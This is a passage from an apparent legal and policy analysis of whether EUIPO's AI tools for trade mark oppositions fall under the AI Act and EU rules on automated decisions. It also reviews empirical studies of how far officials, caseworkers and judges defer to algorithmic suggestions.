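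However, an opposition is a stage in EUIPO's own decision on whether to register a mark, and the applicant cannot choose another forum. Article 170 of the Trade Mark Regulation provides for a separate mediation centre, which suggests that the legislature did not regard oppositions as alternative dispute resolution. A broad reading would also cover many of the quasi-adjudicative bodies that the Commission excludes from the first half of the same entry. This last objection seems the strongest, so an opposition tool is probably not high-risk. The Commission could remove the doubt by adding a patent or trade mark office to its examples.

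EUIPO could not avoid the high-risk category by arguing that the parties are companies or that it has promised that a human makes the final decision. Some entries in Annex III cover only the evaluation of natural persons (human beings, not companies), but point 8(a) has no such limit. In the Commission's view, human involvement does not change a system's purpose, and a provider cannot escape the high-risk category simply by requiring human involvement.

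### Which tools would qualify for an exemption

Even if the Commission or the Court brought oppositions within point 8(a), some tools could be exempt. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a completed human activity, or does preparatory work for an assessment. It also exempts a system that detects departures from earlier decision-making patterns, provided that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. These exemptions rest on the idea that such tools do not materially influence the outcome. They never apply to a system that profiles people, for example by predicting how reliable they are.

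The Commission reads the exemptions narrowly. It would not let a provider argue separately that a tool poses little risk, so EUIPO would have to fit each tool into one of the four exemptions. The table applies the Commission's examples, most of which concern tools for judges, to the kinds of help an opposition examiner might receive.

| Tool | Likely treatment if oppositions were covered |
|---|---|
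| Keyword search of past decisions | Not high-risk, or exempt as a narrow procedural task |
| Precedents selected by analysing the facts of the case | High-risk |
| Prediction that kefir and jam are dissimilar | High-risk, because it evaluates one element of the case |
| Suggested outcome or draft reasons | High-risk |
| Check of a finished finding against past practice | Exempt if proper human review follows |

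EUIPO's current retrieval services could be exempt or not, depending on how they work. If an examiner types in "kefir" and reads the results, the service resembles a search engine. If the software takes the two lists of goods and selects the decisions that match, it analyses the facts of the case. The service for signs seems closer to the second, because it finds past pairs of signs that resemble the pair in dispute. The distinction between searching and analysing facts is hard to defend in places. The Commission would exempt a case-law database that accepts questions in natural language and summarises the results, although a judge could easily describe the facts of a case in such a question.

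EUIPO could not avoid the problem by dividing a tool into modules, because the Commission assesses combined systems as a whole. One of its examples is software for judges that finds similar cases and then suggests text based on their outcomes. The 2022 version of EUIPO's goods comparison tool, which showed neighbouring pairs with a prediction, had much the same structure.

As the last row of the table shows, a tool that compares an examiner's finished finding with past decisions can qualify for an exemption, while a tool that gives the examiner a prediction beforehand cannot, even though the two could share much of their software. The comparison tool may report that a finding departs from earlier practice and supply information about the discrepancy, but it must not propose a new assessment. The examiner then has to reconsider the finding together with the material that led to it. This order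 at least ensures that the examiner has formed a view before the software can influence it.

### What high-risk status would require, and when

If EUIPO's tools were high-risk, it would have duties as a deployer, the body that uses a system. It would also have duties as a provider if it developed the tools itself or put them into service under its own name. Article 14, as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves. A warning on the screen might meet this requirement even if it didn't change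 anyone's behaviour.

Article 26 requires the office that uses the tool to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. "Support" could reasonably include enough time to check the predictions, although the Act does not mention time. EUIPO would also have to monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. An appeal can last longer than that, so an office that kept logs only for the minimum period could delete them before anyone needed them.

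Some duties would apply before an examiner saw any prediction. Under Articles 13 and 15 of the AI Act, the provider must declare the system's accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. EUIPO's examiners could therefore consult these figures rather than rely on a colleague's recommendation. As a public body, EUIPO would also have to assess the tool's impact on fundamental rights under Article 27, including how it would organise human oversight.

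Article 86 gives the person affected a right to have the deployer explain the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. The right applies if the decision rests on the output of a listed high-risk system, has legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the person's view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. In an opposition, the duty to state reasons already covers the main elements of the decision, but an explanation of the AI system's role would be new.

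It is unclear whether a company could use Article 86. The article refers to "any affected person", whereas Article 26(11), on telling people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them, refers expressly to natural persons. Companies have some fundamental rights, including a right to property. In *Anheuser-Busch v Portugal* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights held that this right can protect even an application to register a trade mark. A company has a reasonable argument, though the Act's emphasis on individuals counts against it.

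The high-risk duties in Articles 8 to 27 do not yet apply to the uses listed in Annex III. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. The EU published this amendment on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026 because it is in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone. But a party would struggle to use it now because Article 6, which determines what is high-risk, was also postponed.

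The deadline could be even later for tools that EUIPO already uses. A system put into service before December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for "public authorities" must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. That phrase very probably includes EU agencies, although Article 26(8) mentions public authorities and EU bodies separately, which gives slight support to the opposite view.

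Article 4 of the AI Act requires every provider and deployer, however its AI system is classified, to take measures to support AI literacy among its staff. Before the Digital Omnibus softened this duty, they had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises EU bodies' compliance with the Act and their handling of personal data.

### The ban on solely automated decisions

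Article 24 of Regulation (EU) 2018/1725 already applies to EUIPO. It gives individuals the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions cover contracts between the individual and EUIPO, explicit consent, and decisions that EU law authorises with suitable safeguards. The Trade Mark Regulation does not clearly authorise solely automated decisions in oppositions.

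The important word is "solely". Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to companies and national authorities, has almost the same wording, and EU law requires courts to interpret matching provisions of the two regulations in the same way. In *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document, the Dutch data protection authority takes "solely" to mean without meaningful human intervention. On that reading, three names on a decision would not count as meaningful intervention if none of those people had considered the question.

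The Court of Justice took this further in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21) in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sends the score to lenders. A person who had been refused a loan asked for details of the calculation, but SCHUFA gave only a general outline and withheld the rest as a trade secret. It argued that only the lender had made a decision.

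The Court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The national court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, so the score at least significantly affected the applicant. The Court also reasoned that treating the score as mere preparation would leave a gap in protection, because the lender would have to explain the decision but would generally lack the information to do so, and the agency that held the information would have no such duty. The Court added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so nobody has to invoke it for it to apply.

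If a prediction of "dissimilar" led to rejection in almost all cases, one could argue by analogy that the prediction was the real decision, whoever signed the document. But the gap that concerned the Court arose because two separate organisations were involved. EUIPO has both the tool and the duty to give reasons, so a court could hold it responsible without treating the prediction as a decision. The judgment also doesn't examine why lenders followed the score. Examiners might follow nearly every prediction because they check each one and nearly all are right, and it would be odd to call their careful decisions automated because the tool is accurate. A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence of a missing human check without also knowing what examiners do when the tool is wrong.

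*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerned what a person can learn about such a decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither an algorithm nor a description of every step would be enough. Telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which would weigh the interests on both sides.

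A similar explanation of an opposition tool might show which past pairs its prediction was based on and whether it would still have predicted "dissimilar" for a narrower term than "milk products". That would help an opponent much more than the software's code. The Court's approach to trade secrets would also make it harder for EUIPO to refuse an explanation just because an outside supplier considered its method confidential.

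### Human review of automated matches

The Court's most detailed account of human review is in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), decided in June 2022. The case concerned an EU directive under which police units check airline passengers' data against databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. An official must individually review every match before the unit passes it on. The Court noted that in 2018 and 2019, this review had found the match wrong for at least five out of six people identified.

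The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly. Member states must give reviewers clear rules and objective criteria, so that officials treat similar matches consistently. The units must keep records of the processing so that others can check its lawfulness. The authorities that receive the results must take the human review into account and, where appropriate, prefer it to the automated result. The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their assessment criteria, or the weight given to them, without human intervention. One reason was that nobody might be able to explain why such a system had produced a match, which could deprive the passenger of an effective remedy.

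This judgment does not bind EUIPO when it decides oppositions. The directive allows large-scale surveillance of individuals, which interferes with their privacy far more than comparing goods such as kefir and jam does. But the Court required standards for the review and records that someone else could inspect, in addition to the presence of an official. EUIPO could meet similar requirements without much difficulty, since it already has detailed criteria for comparing goods.

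### What changes when the parties are companies

All three judgments concerned individuals, while many trade mark owners are companies. Regulation 2018/1725 protects information about identifiable natural persons, so a company can't normally rely on Article 24 or the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet*. In *Volker und Markus Schecke* (2010), the Court accepted that a legal entity may claim protection for its data if its official name identifies a natural person. But the Court was interpreting the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, not the GDPR, so the judgment would be weak support for extending Article 24 to every company named after its founder.

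An applicant can also be a natural person, such as a sole trader. Even then, Article 24 may not apply, because it concerns the processing of personal data and the words "kefir" and "jam" are not about anyone. The trader would have to argue that the list of goods becomes personal data when EUIPO links it to a named applicant and uses it to decide that person's rights. This argument has some support in *Nowak* (2017), where the Court read personal data broadly enough to include a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them. A credit score is much more clearly personal data, since it predicts how a particular person will behave.

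The result is a little arbitrary, because a baker who trades under their own name might be able to invoke a ban on solely automated decisions but could not do so after setting up a company. The company would still have the rights that the Trade Mark Regulation gives every party, including the right to reasons. It could also rely on part of the reasoning in *Ligue des droits humains*, where the Court's concern about unexplainable matches drew on Article 47 of the Charter, which guarantees an effective remedy to companies as well as individuals. The company could argue by analogy that a finding nobody at EUIPO can explain deprives it of a proper appeal, and it would not have to show that the tool processed any personal data.

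### Guidance for EU bodies

The EDPS gives more practical detail than either law in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (September 2025), part of a series on technology and data protection. The paper corrects several common assumptions. *12 Myths About Automated Decision-Making Systems Per the EDPS* (2025), by the law firm Fox Rothschild, lists some of them, including the beliefs that automation does not influence human judgement and that a decision under human supervision is not automated. Another is that systems reliably hand control to humans in unusual situations. The EDPS responds that most systems cannot accurately detect their own limits. A tool used at EUIPO might therefore give a confident "dissimilar" for a new kind of product instead of leaving the comparison blank.

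The guidance also sets out conditions for effective oversight, which Fox Rothschild summarises in *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2025). The operator must be able to override the system and must have the information to evaluate its output, and should be able to act independently "without fear of repercussions". EUIPO would not meet the last condition if it penalised examiners who fell behind because they had rejected predictions.

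In May 2026 the EDPS followed this with a checklist on human intervention. The law firm DLA Piper notes that it is addressed to EU institutions, bodies, offices and agencies, so it is meant for organisations like EUIPO. The EDPS (2026) wants organisations to define and document their oversight and support it with training and technical safeguards. How formal the oversight has to be depends on the risk to individuals and society. A trade mark dispute between companies would probably justify less formal oversight than a decision on an asylum claim.

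EUIPO's own rules on generative AI cover a narrower subject but bind its staff more directly. According to Kangxin, Communication No 1/2026 replaced guidelines from 2023 partly because the AI Act had since come into force. It distinguishes between public, restricted, confidential and secret information and regulates what staff may put into a prompt. These rules matter in oppositions because a party may submit confidential sales figures to prove that it has used its mark. Staff must also check outputs for possible copyright problems, and new staff must take the "AI Driving Licence" course, which EUIPO introduced in 2025.

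The communication instructs staff to review AI output critically, however the debate about high-risk status is resolved. A losing party would have some difficulty enforcing that instruction. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), the Court of Justice held that an authority may not depart from its published rules of practice in a particular case without good reason, but those rules were meant to affect outsiders, and rules about how staff use software have less obvious external effects. The party would do better to argue that the decision lacked proper reasons or that the case was not examined carefully.

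The European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about EU institutions, has a stricter rule. Its staff may use an AI tool for research and for summarising documents, but not for making recommendations, assessing admissibility or determining outcomes. This rule is easier to check than an instruction to review AI output critically, because an auditor only has to find out whether anyone used the tool for a forbidden task. But if EUIPO adopted it, the office could not use predictions that might make its decisions more consistent.

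### Green's objection to oversight rules

Most of these rules assume that a person who has the authority, training and information to catch a machine's mistakes will usually catch them. Green (2022) disputes this in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, a study of 41 policies from around the world, 23 of them proposed or adopted laws. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement when an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. He found that the policies rarely cited evidence that people could provide this oversight, and that most of the available research suggested they could not do so reliably.

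Green's second criticism is that if human oversight does not work, requiring it can make matters worse, because it gives an agency a reason to adopt a tool that it would otherwise have had to justify. The public sees a human in charge and worries less about the tool's errors, and when something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can shift the blame to the official. EUIPO partly fits this description. It has repeatedly promised that humans will make the final decisions, but its public descriptions of the goods comparison tool contain no measured error rate.

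Green proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages, rather than banning governments from using algorithms or letting algorithms decide alone. First, an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the algorithm improves human decisions and that the planned form of oversight works. Without enough evidence, the agency should not add the algorithm to the process. Second, the agency would publish its justification and could use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

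The best reply to Green's criticism is that it sets the wrong standard for a tool like EUIPO's. Examiners also make mistakes without AI, and they disagree with one another. Even if they miss some of the tool's errors, they may still decide better with it than without it, for example because it finds a precedent they would have overlooked. Much of the concern about government algorithms comes from criminal justice and welfare, where officials must predict how a person will behave. An opposition examiner, by contrast, can check the tool's prediction against known legal criteria and the parties' arguments. Officials reviewing passenger data rejected most of the matches, which shows that officials do not always defer. But they knew that false matches were common, and an examiner who has seen 50 correct predictions in a row may be less alert.

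This reply weakens the claim that oversight is useless, but evidence is still needed. Green wants an agency to show that examiners decide better with a tool before adopting it, and EUIPO could test this on old files at modest cost. His second stage, public approval, is harder to justify for every tool, since for a better search function it would cost more than it was worth. For tools that predict findings or draft reasons, EUIPO could publish its test results and ask for approval from its Management Board, on which the member states, the Commission and the European Parliament are represented.

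The AI Act requires some of what Green wants, including a declaration of the system's accuracy and an impact assessment before use, but not public approval. These duties apply only to high-risk systems, and opposition tools probably fall outside that category. If they do, the Act allows EUIPO to rely on the examiner's check without first showing that it works.

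## Whether officials defer to suggestions

If EUIPO relies on its examiners to catch a tool's mistakes, it needs to know how many they catch. It can most easily count how often they agree with the tool, but that number is less informative than an office might expect.

### Agreement, over-reliance and under-reliance

An office that knows which of its tool's suggestions were right can calculate three rates:

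- Agreement rate = accepted suggestions ÷ all suggestions
- Over-reliance rate = accepted wrong suggestions ÷ all wrong suggestions
- Under-reliance rate = rejected right suggestions ÷ all right suggestions

In an invented example, a tool makes 1,000 suggestions about whether goods are similar, and 900 are right. Examiners accept 885 of the right suggestions and 85 of the 100 wrong ones. Their agreement rate is 97%, their over-reliance rate (wrong suggestions accepted) is 85%, and their under-reliance rate (right suggestions rejected) is 15 out of 900, or 1.7%. If they replace every wrong suggestion they reject with the correct finding, the office ends up with 885 + 15 = 900 correct findings. Its accuracy is 90%, the same as the tool's alone, because the examiners corrected 15 of the tool's mistakes but also rejected 15 right suggestions.

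Now suppose the tool is right 97% of the time and the examiners check it perfectly. They accept all 970 correct suggestions and reject all 30 wrong ones, so the agreement rate is again 97%.

| | Poor checking, tool 90% right | Perfect checking, tool 97% right |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted | 885 of 900 | 970 of 970 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 85 of 100 | 0 of 30 |
| Agreement rate | 97% | 97% |
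| Over-reliance rate | 85% | 0% |
| Under-reliance rate | 1.7% | 0% |
| Final accuracy | 90% | 100% |

If p is the tool's accuracy, o the over-reliance rate and u the under-reliance rate, the agreement rate is p(1 − u) + (1 − p)o. When p is high, o has little effect on agreement because it is multiplied by 1 − p, which is small. If officials correct every wrong suggestion they reject, the final accuracy is p(1 − u) + (1 − p)(1 − o). Officials therefore improve on the tool only if the mistakes they catch, (1 − p)(1 − o), outnumber the right answers they reject, pu.

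If an office improved its tool to 97% accuracy and the examiners in the left-hand column kept the same habits, then in 1,000 cases they would correct four or five of the tool's 30 mistakes and change about 16 right answers to wrong ones. The final accuracy would be just under 96%, better than before but worse than the tool alone.

Even the over-reliance rate does not measure deference, because an examiner who studies the file may still make the same mistake as the tool. If examiners working without a suggestion would have made the same mistake in 40 of the 100 cases, the suggestions could account for only 45 of the 85 wrong findings. To separate deference from mistakes officials would have made anyway, a researcher must either include a comparison group that sees no suggestion or ask officials for their own answer before showing them the tool's.

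### Two low override rates

Critics of automated decision-making often cite two European systems that staff rarely overrode. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, they did so in about 0.6% of cases. In Catalonia, prison staff have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to rate prisoners' risk of reoffending. According to reports from 2021, staff disagreed with it in 3.2% of cases.

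Both figures are 100% minus the agreement rate, so they have the same weakness. If the tool's error rate is known, however, they can be used to estimate the minimum level of over-reliance, because each override can catch at most one mistake. If the Polish software was wrong in 10% of cases, the clerks let through at least 94% of its mistakes. If it was wrong in only 0.6%, the clerks could have caught every mistake. For RisCanvi, an error rate of 20% would mean that staff accepted at least 84% of its mistakes.

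The Polish figure suggests that clerks weren't checking much, since a short computerised interview is unlikely to have put more than 99% of unemployed people into the right profile. But confirming this would require first establishing what the right profile was. RisCanvi is even harder to assess, because a high-risk rating can be right even if the prisoner never reoffends. The override rates are a reason to investigate such systems, but they are not enough to show whether officials are checking the suggestions properly.

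### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Psychologists have documented two opposite ways of misusing a tool. People with automation bias may act on a wrong suggestion despite evidence against it, or miss a problem because the tool did not flag it. For example, an examiner could accept a wrong suggestion of "dissimilar", or overlook a contrary precedent that the search tool failed to retrieve. People with algorithm aversion tend to reject a tool's output even when it is better than their own judgement, often after seeing the tool make a mistake. The AI Act names only automation bias, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of that choice.

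The evidence for the two tendencies comes from rather different kinds of task. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) point out in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, such as flying highly automated aircraft or identifying a disease, where a person could in principle discover the true answer. Researchers have mostly found algorithm aversion in forecasting tasks, such as predicting sales or students' grades, where everyone is sometimes wrong.

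Most of the research on public officials concerns forecasts, such as whether a child will be removed from home or a defendant will reoffend. Comparing goods is closer to diagnosis, because the examiner applies legal criteria to two existing lists and does not predict anyone's behaviour. Even if officials resist forecasts, examiners may be more likely to trust a suggested finding on similarity.

### Three Dutch experiments

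Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, tested whether people follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert. Participants played members of a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. They saw a personnel officer's written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted the teacher's performance. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and others that consultants had, and described the scores as 95% accurate in both cases. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe.

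The first two experiments used ordinary citizens, who can sit on Dutch school boards, and the third used civil servants. The table shows how many participants followed the score by letting the lowest-scoring teacher go.

| Experiment | Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
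| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Only the difference among civil servants was statistically significant, and it was the opposite of what automation bias would predict. But the Dutch government had resigned a few weeks before the study over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a risk factor and had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap was smaller (6.9% against 8.8%) and no longer significant. The scandal may therefore explain the result better than any general tendency among civil servants.

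The researchers also looked for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice mainly when it fits a stereotype. In the second experiment, 12.3% of participants followed a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan surname and 8.6% when the teacher had a typical Dutch one, with no significant difference between algorithmic and human advice. Among the civil servants, the pattern was reversed, with 5.0% following the low score for the Moroccan surname and 8.3% for the Dutch one. Goods do not attract stereotypes in this way, but an examiner may have a strong first impression of them and might accept a prediction more readily when it matches that impression.

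The experiments compare deference to an algorithm with deference to a human expert, so they do not measure how much people defer to advice in general. If 90% of participants in both groups had followed the score, the researchers would have found no automation bias as they define it, even though nearly everyone had deferred. No group saw only the written evaluations, so it is unclear how many participants would have let the lowest-scoring teacher go if they had seen no scores. In the first experiment, 11.2% of the participants with algorithmic scores chose to let go the teacher who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation. That is almost as many as followed the score, so some of the apparent following could be noise.

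Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had a good reason for their design. They wanted to know what is special about algorithms, and a study that compares algorithmic advice with no advice cannot show whether people are responding to the algorithm or to any professional-looking number. But the source of the advice matters less for an examiner's legal responsibility, because an examiner who adopted a colleague's view of kefir and jam without thinking would also have failed to judge the question.

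The low percentages are still partly reassuring, because most people followed the evidence when it clearly contradicted the score and was right next to it. An examiner is in a similar position if the opponent has argued convincingly that the goods are similar. But if the parties have submitted little about the goods, the file may contain nothing to contradict a wrong prediction.

### The European Commission's experiment on human overseers

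*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) ran in the summer of 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The experiment included a group without AI advice. Each participant made 12 choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. Participants earned more if they hired someone who had done well at the sums or lent to someone who had repaid a lot.

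One group of 460 participants chose without AI advice. Another 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned the generic group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not make participants more selective. They were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and followed each in 55% of cases. Their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic AI. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their choices but not nationality bias. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

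The JRC's policy team has described these results in two ways. The EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". In January 2025, the EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow the unfair AI as the fair one. The two descriptions are compatible. Someone who chose between two applicants by tossing a coin would agree with the AI about half the time, so 55% agreement is weak evidence of reliance. People who pay little attention to advice are also unlikely to notice which advice is biased, and a small influence in the same direction can add up over thousands of decisions.

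The experiment does not give an over-reliance rate either, because discriminatory advice could still be right about who would perform well. In the researchers' own tests, which did not use separate test data, the generic AI was right about 91–92% of the time and the fair one about 85%. Since participants were paid for picking good performers, following the generic AI may have been a sensible way to earn more. For EUIPO, the useful finding is that an on-screen warning about a tool's particular weakness may not lead examiners to check the tool more carefully where that weakness matters.

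### Child welfare workers

Much of the field evidence comes from American child welfare offices, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In several counties, software helps them by scoring each report from 1 to 20 based on the family's records.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 recorded meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports. The county had randomly chosen which teams could see a risk score. The teams with access first reviewed the family's history and the new report and discussed what to do. They opened the score only after this discussion, and were supposed to consider it before making a final decision.

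The researchers found no statistically significant relationship between scores and decisions. They found two cases in which a high score changed the decision, and in both the team acted on a report it had meant to dismiss. Caseworkers mostly ignored scores in the middle of the range, and one called them "useless". When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they usually explained why the tool must be wrong, for instance because it gave too much weight to old incidents or lacked context. Some of these explanations were well founded, since the software did not use the new report. Others were guesses about how the software worked, and some caseworkers admitted that they had not read the training material.

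The caseworkers were just as uncritical of scores that agreed with them, and the researchers never saw anyone question one. The caseworkers had already made up their minds, so this was not deference, but a score that matches a wrong first judgement can make people more confident in it. The study covers one county soon after the tool's introduction, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. It is good evidence that people who have already discussed a case rarely change their minds because of a score. That finding may not apply to an examiner who sees "dissimilar" before reading the lists of goods.

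A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see how officials act when a tool is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied decisions there between 2015 and 2017. After the county introduced its tool in August 2016, the fault miscalculated some inputs, so some scores staff saw were too high or too low. The tool also flagged the highest-risk reports for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss them.

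Staff investigated 66% of the flagged reports, but only 57% of those that the tool flagged by mistake. They were also good at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest.

The 57% overstates the tool's influence if read as an over-reliance rate. Staff investigated about 45% of all reports anyway, so they would probably have investigated many of the wrongly flagged ones without a flag. Reports flagged "by mistake" were also only ones whose score the software had miscalculated, and the children in them were not necessarily safe. Still, the staff clearly did not follow the tool blindly. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest this was partly because staff could look up the underlying records and had learned the job before the tool arrived.

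*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) uses a larger dataset from a county in the western United States, with about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, each covering one child in one report. For technical reasons, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. The researchers conclude that access to the score made teams less likely to follow up low-risk reports and had no such effect on higher-risk ones. The effects were modest and faded over time, although staff seem to have consulted the score more often. Staff may have learned to anticipate the score, or they may have opened it and ignored it.

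These results are less solid than the size of the dataset suggests. The abstract describes a difference-in-differences design, which would compare how morning and afternoon decisions changed when the tool arrived, but the researchers write in their limitations section that unreliable timestamps made this impossible. The main regressions use only 6,845 observations. Morning and afternoon teams also received somewhat different kinds of reports, and after the tool was introduced the morning teams followed up 48% of theirs, compared with 37% for the afternoon teams. It is therefore hard to be sure how much of any difference is due to the score. Vaithianathan also directs or works with a research centre in Auckland that helped develop the Douglas County tool.

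*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a clearer effect from a randomised trial in Northampton County, which covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors there received a score together with the usual records. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and to fewer later reports of maltreatment. It made little difference for lower-risk children. So a score can change decisions considerably, apparently for the better. Supervisors may have been more open to the score because they received it with the file, whereas the Douglas County teams saw it after their discussion. But the decisions were also different, since the Northampton County ones concerned families already under investigation.

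Adopting risk tools may have only a small average effect. Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, compared 121 counties in eight states and estimated that adopting the tools for investigations reduced confirmed maltreatment among investigated children by around 1%. This average is weak evidence of how much officials defer, because some may follow a tool closely while others ignore it.

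### Employment caseworkers

Officials can also respond to a tool by changing which cases they work on. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) reports a field experiment in public employment offices in the Swiss canton of Fribourg, using data from 2013 and 2014. Software predicted how long each of 3,183 job seekers would be unemployed. The 86 caseworkers first recorded their own forecasts, then saw the software's predictions for a randomly selected half of the job seekers. The canton wanted the caseworkers to identify people at risk of long-term unemployment and help them early.

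The caseworkers did the opposite. They became more likely to arrange a second meeting within a month for people who the software predicted would find work quickly, and these people then left unemployment sooner. The caseworkers changed little in how they treated people who were predicted to stay unemployed for a long time. The predictions only modestly affected the caseworkers' own forecasts, but the researchers measured this for only 1,174 job seekers and about three months later, when the caseworkers had already learned a lot from other sources.

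Arni and Körtner attribute the result to caseworkers' concern about blame. A supervisor who sees that the software predicted a quick return to work may hold the caseworker responsible if it does not happen, so the caseworker puts more effort into these cases. If the software predicted long unemployment, the caseworker has an excuse. They reject the simpler explanation that caseworkers prefer easy cases, because caseworkers without a prediction did not favour people whom they themselves expected to find work quickly. The blame explanation fits the data, but Arni and Körtner developed it to account for these results and did not test it separately.

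The software's predictions were also poor. They explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people were actually unemployed, while the caseworkers' own forecasts explained 3.3%. Caseworkers who replaced their own forecasts with the software's would have been less accurate. An office that judged the experiment by how closely caseworkers agreed with the software would have missed both this problem and the shift in effort.

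At EUIPO, a supervisor could easily see whether an examiner had departed from a prediction. If the losing party appealed successfully, the examiner might have to explain why they had not followed the tool, whereas an examiner who had accepted a wrong prediction could at least point to it. This could encourage examiners to check predictions of "dissimilar" mainly when they already expected to agree, and to leave doubtful ones unchecked. No one has tested this on opposition examiners, and their work differs from a caseworker's because extra effort can't make products more similar.

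### Judges

Judges are in some ways closer to opposition examiners, because they decide between parties and apply a legal test. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on tools that help judges, mostly in the United States, decide on bail, sentences and parole. They conclude that these tools have had modest effects at most, and that the evidence so far does not suggest over-reliance.

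The strongest evidence they cite is the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges made some decisions with a score called the Public Safety Assessment and others without it. Judges who received its recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their error rates in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges without the score.

The 70% is another agreement rate, and judges would have made many of the recommended decisions anyway. The unchanged error rates are more informative. A later analysis found that the recommendations alone would have led to more errors than the judges made unaided, so widespread deference would probably have raised the judges' error rates. This is evidence against strong deference, but it does not rule out deference in a small number of cases.

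A 30% override rate does not show that the overrides were good. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also discuss a study of 62 judges by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, which found that only some judges did better than the algorithm. Those judges seemed to use information that the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although such an address was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct. An office that simply encouraged its examiners to disagree with a tool more often could therefore make more mistakes.

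The review is not systematic, as its authors acknowledge, and it covers few tools outside the United States. It includes a finding about trade marks from Barton Beebe's 2006 study of American courts, which did not involve AI. Judges who claimed to weigh up to 13 factors when assessing consumer confusion appeared to rely on only two, the similarity of the marks and the proximity of the goods. If EUIPO's examiners simplify in the same way, a prediction about the goods would settle one of the two questions that decide most cases.

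### What makes officials defer more or less

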